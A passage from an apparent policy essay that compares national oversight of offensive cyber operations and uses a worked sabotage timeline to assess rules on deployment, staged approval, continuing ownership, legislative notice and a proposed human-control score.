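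The best-known German case also took place in 2015. Der Spiegel reported the following year that a military unit had broken into an Afghan mobile phone company's network to help locate a kidnapped German aid worker. The Bundestag had approved the wider mission in Afghanistan, but no separate vote on the intrusion is publicly known. The unit reportedly wanted location data and did not disrupt the network, so the government could argue that the intrusion was not a separate armed deployment. The case suggests that a rule requiring approval only for armed deployments can leave out an intrusion that matters to the company and its country.

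The Bundestag votes on missions, not on particular tools, so it could approve military action against State B without revealing that code was already in the railway's systems. This weakens the secrecy objection to the German system, but it also means that members might vote without knowing about the code.

### The Netherlands

The Netherlands has changed the timing of oversight for its intelligence services but not for its armed forces. Before the civilian service (AIVD) or the military one (MIVD) can hack a system, a minister must give permission and an independent board, the TIB, must check whether that permission is lawful. A second body, the CTIVD, supervises the services' work.

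A temporary act that took effect in July 2024 moved part of this checking from the TIB to the CTIVD for investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes. The technical risks of a hack, for example, are now assessed mainly by the CTIVD during the operation. If the people under investigation move to another server, the services can in some cases follow them without a new approval procedure. In exchange, the CTIVD can now order a halt, and the services can appeal to the country's highest administrative court.

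The Dutch government argued that hostile hackers change servers faster than a board can approve requests. Critics feared that the plan would greatly weaken the prior check, and Bert Hubert, a technical expert on the TIB, resigned over it in 2022. Supervision during an operation is better informed, because a board that decides beforehand cannot know what the operators will find. But it works only if the supervisors look at the right moment, whereas a service that needs permission has to go to the board. The Dutch arrangement keeps a prior check on the purpose of a hack and leaves some technical questions until the operation is under way and they can be answered, which seems a reasonable division for long operations.

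These rules do not authorise sabotage by the Dutch armed forces. Military operations abroad need a government decision, and Article 100 of the constitution requires the government to inform parliament in advance when it deploys forces to maintain or promote the international legal order. Deeks lists the Netherlands among the countries that require prior parliamentary approval, but Article 100 is worded as a duty to inform.

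### Canada

Canada gives offensive cyber powers to a civilian agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which also collects signals intelligence. Under a 2019 law, the defence minister can authorise "active" operations, which interfere with foreign targets, and "defensive" ones, which protect Canadian systems. The foreign minister must request or consent to an active operation, but only has to be consulted about a defensive one. An authorisation can last up to a year. The law forbids CSE from causing death or bodily harm intentionally or through criminal negligence.

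One authorisation can cover a class of activities, so the ministers may never see the individual operations. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, an independent body, found that the applications did not give ministers enough detail to understand the scope of what they were approving, and that the authorisations did not define the activities, techniques and targets precisely enough.

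If a minister approves a broad class of operations on day 30, officials decide whether to disable a particular railway, perhaps many months later. The minister has formally approved that operation but has not really decided on it. An independent commissioner must approve CSE's authorisations for foreign intelligence and cybersecurity, but not those for active and defensive operations, which are the most likely to harm somebody.

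The Canadian armed forces act under separate powers. When CSE assists them, it works under their authority and limits rather than its own ministerial authorisations. The same specialists could therefore work on the same foreign network under different rules depending on whose operation it is.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's National Cyber Force combines staff from the Ministry of Defence, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the Secret Intelligence Service and the defence science laboratory. In a 2023 paper, *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice*, the force stated the principles that its operations should be accountable, precise and calibrated. The paper refers to ministerial approval, judicial oversight and parliamentary scrutiny, and to existing laws on intelligence and investigatory powers.

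The principles are sensible but general, and they do not specify when a minister must decide on an operation or when a parliamentary committee must be told. The force publishes almost nothing about individual operations, so outsiders cannot check how it applies the principles. It also combines military and intelligence staff, so it is important to know which powers it is using. An operation under military authority needs different permissions from one under intelligence law.

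The UK Parliament has no legal right to approve military action in advance. Under a convention that Deeks describes and the government accepted in 2011, the House of Commons should have the chance to debate a deployment of forces beforehand, except in an emergency. The government sought approval for military action in Syria in 2013 and lost the vote. In 2018 it joined airstrikes there without seeking approval. Deeks takes this to mean that the convention covers only planned, offensive deployments of forces, and thinks most highly autonomous cyber operations would fall outside it.

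British intelligence law does set a useful time limit. Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, a minister can authorise acts abroad that would otherwise be unlawful under British law, but the authorisation expires after six months unless the minister renews it. If State A's operation depended on such an authorisation from day 30, the permission would expire around day 212, so a minister would have to review the operation after the payload was armed but before it was triggered. A Canadian authorisation issued on the same day could last until well after the last copy was gone.

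## Proposals for fixing responsibility to a stage

A British authorisation that expires after six months requires a minister to reconsider an operation while it is still going on, without anyone having to decide when the capability was deployed. Most other rules depend on a deployment date. Lawmakers could set that date early, when operators place an implant capable of harm, or late, when they trigger it. Instead of setting a single date, lawmakers could require separate approvals for access, arming and effect, or make a named owner responsible for the capability for as long as it exists.

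### Fixing deployment early or late

An early deployment date puts duties on people while they can still carry them out. If State A's tool counts as deployed on day 60, officials have to verify the target and consider how the tool spreads before they leave anything in the rail network, and overseers have months to object. With any later date, these duties may come too late for code that loses contact with its operators.

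An implant capable of harm is hard to define. If the definition covers only implants that already carry a payload, State A can plant one without a payload on day 60 and add the payload on day 200, and the early rule would apply only from day 200, as an arming rule would. A broader definition would also cover implants used for ordinary spying. *Responsible Cyber Offense* (Adams, Aitel and colleagues, 2021) points out that spies and attackers often use the same techniques and tools until they begin to take data or do damage.

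The people who place an implant also know too little to be held responsible for everything that follows. The US National Academies compared cyberattacks with physical attacks and found that a cyberattack's indirect effects usually matter more than its direct ones, and that a cyberattack usually requires more intelligence to succeed than a physical attack does. On day 60, State A has only begun to collect that intelligence.

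A trigger rule works well when a person gives the command, because one identifiable commander decides on day 230, with 170 days of reconnaissance to draw on. The rule also doesn't restrict spying. But if a date or condition starts the payload, responsibility has to be traced back to whoever set it or released the agent, so the rule provides no late decision for the tools that most need one. It also leaves nobody accountable for the capability before the trigger.

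### Separate approvals for access, arming and effect

Adams and colleagues want governments to break cyber operations into their component methods and judge each one separately. They compare two spying campaigns that a rule based only on purpose would treat alike. Russian operators who tampered with SolarWinds software disabled most of their backdoors without using them and concentrated on selected networks. Chinese operators left backdoors with easily guessed passwords on any vulnerable Microsoft Exchange server they could find, which exposed tens of thousands of networks to criminals.

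Staged approval applies the same idea inside a government. Whoever approves access decides which systems the operators may enter and what they may leave there. Whoever approves arming has to know enough about a particular machine to approve placing a payload on it. Whoever gives final approval decides whether the effect is still lawful and worthwhile that day. Each decision then rests on information available at the time. Adams and colleagues would also extend bans on targets to every device hackers pass through, since Russian hackers had used medical devices only as a route to other systems. Under that approach, State A would have to consider hospitals when it chose its route on day 30.

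Each approver may rely on the others. The superior who approves access may leave the question of civilian harm to a later approver, while the commander who approves the effect treats the route as settled, so nobody considers the hospital. Requiring the last approver to confirm that the facts behind the earlier approvals still hold would reduce this risk.

Approval can also be a formality. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which covers AI systems that build, defend and test software, argues that the choice between approving each action and setting limits in advance should depend on the action. Anyone who approves individual actions must see the evidence and the uncertainty, and form a view before seeing the machine's recommendation. An officer who receives an agent's plan with a button marked "approve" would not meet this requirement. The requirement is strict, but sensible for an attack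 that could harm civilians.

### An owner until the last copy is gone

Under continuing ownership, a named person has to review the capability at fixed intervals and either renew its permission or remove it. If the owner does nothing, the permission lapses. This suits planted code, which already needs continuing attention. *Conceptualization and cases of study on cyber operations* (2021) quotes the researcher Schulze, who observes that soldiers need to target a traditional weapon only once, whereas tactical cyber operations need "permanent covert access to a hacked system". Operators therefore already have to check that their access works, and an owner would also have to ask whether State A should still have it.

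Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) describe a version of this in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They report that Australian defence policy requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for each function that uses AI, and a document whenever accountability passes to someone else. They propose a register that records each system, the limits of the officer's authority and every copy an agent makes of itself. Each copy would shut down when its mission ended, and a model update after the legal review would prompt a new check. An officer who inherited State A's operation on day 210 would at least receive a list of the systems and copies and where they were. The proposal is still a design, and Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

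An owner may be responsible for something that nobody can reach. If State A loses contact with the implant on day 100, the next review can record only that its condition is unknown. Punishing the owner for that alone would be unfair. But the owner can still report the loss, stop further spread where possible, and ask superiors whether to warn anyone.

The victims may have to remove the remaining copies. *An Introduction to Cyber Peacekeeping* (2017) proposes "malware action", modelled on mine clearance. Peacekeepers would examine computers, record which are infected, contain the malware and remove it. State A could help by handing over a description of its tool, much as an army hands over its minefield maps. This would reveal its methods, so State A is more likely to agree after a war than during one.

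Continuing ownership and staged approval work better together than separately. The owner is responsible for the capability during the long intervals between decisions, and the approvals prevent the owner from arming or triggering the payload alone.

### What technical limits can add

Technical limits can support any of these rules, because a reviewer can test them.

A target check makes the payload look for particular equipment before it acts. A commander can learn from the check what kind of machine the payload can damage, but not whom that machine serves. *A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage* (Raymond, Conti and colleagues, 2013) surveyed controls in malicious software since 1982 and ranked Stuxnet among the most tightly controlled programs ever found. Stuxnet acted on one model of controller only if at least 33 devices for regulating motor speed were attached to it.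 Other infected machines kept working, but their owners still had to clean them. *Challenges of Civilian Distinction in Cyberwarfare* estimates the total cost to bystanders at $2.4 million or more. That figure includes a rough guess that criminals who reused Stuxnet's methods caused 10,000 incidents costing about $100 each.

Even when one function has an end date, others may continue after it, as Stuxnet 0.5 showed. A limit can also fail. According to Raymond and colleagues, a later version of Stuxnet was supposed to delete itself after 21 days, and from a memory stick after three infections, but neither limit worked. A reviewer who read the design without testing it would have missed both failures.

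A loss-of-contact rule sets what the software does when it can no longer receive orders, so the commander knows how long it may continue alone. Blycha and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional rescue drone in the mountains. A chip inside the drone checks each manoeuvre against the mission plan, and the drone's authority ends at the plan's limits even if headquarters cannot reach it. State A would have no such chip, because its tool runs on State B's computers. Loss of contact could also mean that the tool has stopped, that the defenders have found it, or that it is still running behind a broken link.

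Testing removal gives the owner evidence that an order to delete the software works and shows how long deletion takes. Flame, a program that researchers identified in 2012, could receive a module that wiped it from an infected computer. A deletion order does not reach a machine that is switched off or a copy in a backup. Adams and colleagues go further and say that operators should be able to stop a self-spreading program "at all times". Taken literally, this would rule out sending such a program into a closed network, as Stuxnet's makers did. That restriction may be the right default for a tool that could harm civilians.

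Tamper-evident records are logs that show whether anyone has altered them. They let a reviewer establish who approved what, which version of the software ran, and what it did. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) proposes such a log for software that defends an organisation's own network, stored where the software cannot rewrite it. It also proposes suspending the software's authority to act if a rehearsed recovery fails or takes too long. In one of its scenarios, nobody has given the software information about an approved file transfer, so the software wrongly classifies it as ransomware and cuts off a server that customers need. Staff could have intervened in time, the recovery works, and the log is complete enough to explain the mistake, but keeping the log did not prevent it.

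Records are harder to keep on an enemy's network. An agent has to either send its log out, which may expose the agent, or store the log where State B can delete it. State A also controls any logs it receives, so outsiders would still depend on State A to share them.

### A 72-hour notice to legislators

Two papers from October 2026, which share some authors, propose rules based on some of these ideas. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak et al., 2026) would require governments to notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising the deployment of any offensive cyber system that can act without a person approving each engagement and could affect civilian infrastructure. Purely defensive tools would be exempt.

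The notice would confirm that the government had identified who deployed the system and who commanded the deployment, and had assessed proportionality. It would also describe the range of targets and foreseeable side effects, but omit the secret evidence. The oversight body could question the technical reviewers in a closed session and publish a redacted finding. Malik and colleagues argue that officials can easily fake a written assurance, but would find it much harder to keep a false story consistent under repeated questioning. They concede that legislators tend to avoid such laborious oversight, and that nobody has directly tested their idea on secret operations.

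The larger obstacle is that most of the bodies examined could not lawfully receive the notice. Australia's intelligence committee may not review particular operations, past, current or proposed. In Britain, the committee and the prime minister must both be satisfied that a matter is not part of an ongoing operation before the committee can consider it. French law withholds information about current operations and the government's instructions about them. Germany's intelligence oversight panel does not cover the armed forces' cyber units, and India's defence committee has no legal right to secret briefings. Only the US intelligence committees could receive the notice, and only for operations under Title 50, which would exclude most military operations.

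Malik and colleagues take their solution from Canada, where a minister can block a review of an ongoing operation if the review would be harmful, but must give reasons, and the block ends with the operation. They would keep this power to delay review and add a duty to notify when an operation is authorised. The duty to notify is the best part of the proposal, because someone outside the executive would know that the operation existed even if the review had to wait.

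Their account of American law is incomplete. They contrast the 48-hour notice for certain lethal operations with quarterly briefings on cyber operations, but omit the two 48-hour cyber rules in sections 395 and 396. Their proposal would still change a good deal, because the notice period would start at the authorisation, whereas under those rules it starts at the operation or the use of the weapon.

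They also point out that if the duty depends on an internal finding about who commanded the deployment, the government can evade it by never making that finding. They would therefore attach the duty to the authorisation itself, but they do not specify which approval in a long operation is the deployment authorisation. State A's notice could be due by day 33 if that authorisation is the approval of access, or by day 203 if it is the order to arm. The earlier date is safer, provided that State A has to update the notice before arming.

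### A score for human control

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes mandatory reviews, a rule on liability and a numerical test of human control. States party to the First Additional Protocol would have to review every autonomous cyber weapon under Article 36, with an independent AI governance expert and a specialist in the law of armed conflict on the review panel. They would deposit the findings with the ICRC within 90 days of the weapon becoming ready for use. A legislature would have to authorise any deployment that permitted civilian targets.

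The test scores a system from 0 to 1 on five dimensions, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds the results. The table shows the calculation for Industroyer2, the program meant to cut Ukraine's power in April 2022, using Nayak and colleagues' scores.

| Dimension | What earns a 1 | Weight | Score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | The deployer has studied the system's behaviour in all expected conditions | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
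| Predict | The deployer can list the targets in advance | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.038 |
| Override | A designated operator can always abort | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.054 |
| Time | Hours or more pass between an action becoming visible and becoming irreversible | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Audit | A body outside the unit can review a log of every action | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.028 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.19 |

The pass mark depends on the target. If *p* is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, and *R* is the minimum acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm, then:

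pass mark = 0.7 × *p* + 0.3 × (1 − 1/*R*)

With *p* at 0.85 and *R* at 15, the threshold is 0.595 + 0.28, or 0.875. Industroyer2 scores far below this, as do the other ten real operations in the study, of which Volt Typhoon scores highest at 0.66. Only a hypothetical, carefully governed defensive system passes, with 0.91. If the target is certainly civilian, the threshold rises to 0.98 and that system fails too.

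Some of the inputs are doubtful. Industroyer2's makers wrote its targets into the program, so they could list them in advance. By the paper's criterion, it arguably deserves a Predict score close to 1, not 0.15, which would raise its total to about 0.40. That is still a clear failure but more than twice the published figure. Volt Typhoon may not belong in the study. Nayak and colleagues exclude the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid because people carried it out by hand, and Volt Typhoon's reliance on stolen accounts and ordinary tools suggests that it was also done by hand.

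Nayak and colleagues used the lower score where public reports did not cover a dimension. This biases the results towards their finding that every real operation scored low, although they describe it as a bias against that finding.

The paper acknowledges that the weights and the value of *R* are illustrative. Three instances of a language model also scored the cases independently. Their scores agreed closely, but they gave the imaginary system only 0.80 to 0.82, so the one example that had passed now failed. Agreement among copies of one model is weak evidence that the scores are right, since the copies probably make the same mistakes.

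The formula has a legal problem. Armed forces may not attack a target that is certainly civilian, however well they control the weapon, yet a system with a perfect score of 1 would exceed the 0.98 pass mark. Nayak and colleagues warn that passing does not prove compliance, but putting a number on something the law forbids outright is still risky. The law also sets no ratio of military advantage to civilian harm that could be used as *R*.

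A state could measure some of the inputs for its own systems. Kang and colleagues define the chance of timely intervention as the probability that a qualified person can override the software within a set time. They would estimate it from records of how quickly staff respond, whether the override channel is available and who is on call. State A could make this estimate for its own staff, but could only guess whether its channel into State B's network would survive a war. It could also check a target list and examine logs. Its Understand score would depend on how closely the test network resembled the real one. Other states could verify very little of this without access to secret files.

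The score can also change after release. If the imaginary system lost its only means of aborting, its Override score would fall from 0.95 to 0 and its total from 0.91 to about 0.63. The proposed treaty text requires a passing score only at deployment, so a system could meet the requirement on day 60 and be out of control by day 100.

That text makes a state responsible for harm that an autonomous cyber system causes "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation", whether or not a person chose the target. A state could escape responsibility by showing both that its score had passed and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. This rule is weaker than existing law, which holds State A responsible for its armed forces even when they exceed their orders. If State A's agent ignored a ban on attacking hospitals, State A could argue that the harm was outside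 the authorisation, so the new rule did not apply. Making authorisation sufficient for responsibility and dropping the exception would be safer.

### The four answers on the worked timeline

The table shows who would have to answer for the operation under State A's own rules. State A remains responsible to other states whichever rule it adopts.

| Day | Early rule | Trigger rule | Staged approval | Continuing ownership | Evidence |
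|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: legal review | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody yet | Review file and test results |
| 30: access approved | Nobody | Nobody | Superior who approves access | Owner named in the approval | Signed approval |
| 45: entry | Nobody | Nobody | Same superior | Owner | Operators' log, perhaps the supplier's records |
| 60: implant | Commander who orders it, if it counts as capable of harm | Nobody | Same superior | Owner | Operators' log and a copy of the implant |
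| 190: war begins | Same commander | Nobody | Nobody new | Owner, who must review it | Record of the review, under ownership only |
| 200: arming | Same commander | Nobody yet | Commander who approves arming | Owner and that commander | Arming order and target checks |
| 230: trigger | Same commander | Whoever gives the command, or set the date or condition | Commander who approves the effect | Owner and that commander | Command log, if there was a command |
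| 231: hospital | Same commander | Same person as on day 230 | Unclear, because three approvals contributed | Owner, along with anyone who approved a step carelessly | State C's technical findings |
| 260: last copy gone | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | Nobody, unless an approval covered removal | Owner | Removal log for the copies State A could reach |

Between day 60 and day 200, only continuing ownership requires anyone to make and record a new decision. The early rule keeps the same commander responsible throughout, even if that person changed jobs on day 90 and can no longer stop anything.

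If State A releases an AI agent that can arm without waiting for a person, the superior who approved its release has in effect given all three approvals at once.

### Cost, speed, secrecy and relabelling

Continuing ownership probably takes the most work of the four proposals. A command that reviewed each of its 300 implants every 90 days would complete about 1,200 reviews a year, or roughly five every working day. It could reduce that load by reviewing spying implants less often than armed payloads and by retiring access that nobody needs. A command that cannot keep up with its reviews has probably planted too many implants.

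Staged approval adds delay when time may be short. For a payload that has been in place for months, State A can reduce the delay by preparing the final approval in advance and leaving only the latest facts to check.

Every additional approver or reviewer is another person who could leak the operation, so the trigger rule is the easiest to keep secret. But secrecy prevents people from learning from mistakes. Lin (2017) cites Michael Hayden, a former head of both the National Security Agency and the CIA, as noting that even the phrase "offensive cyber operations" was classified as recently as the early 2000s. The public knows that Stuxnet's limits failed because outside researchers took the program apart. A reviewer who never hears of such failures in other units' tools may well approve a tool that fails in the same way.

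Each rule also gives officials a reason to relabel their actions. Under the early rule they would leave out the payload and call the implant a means of access. Under the trigger rule everything before the effect counts as preparation. Under staged approval they could describe arming as maintenance. Under the ownership rule an owner who wants to avoid a review could report an implant as lost or transfer it to a contractor. The ownership rule is the hardest to evade if it covers any usable access to a foreign system, whatever its purpose, and continues after a transfer or a loss of contact. An auditor could then compare the register with the operators' logs without deciding whether an implant was for spying or sabotage.
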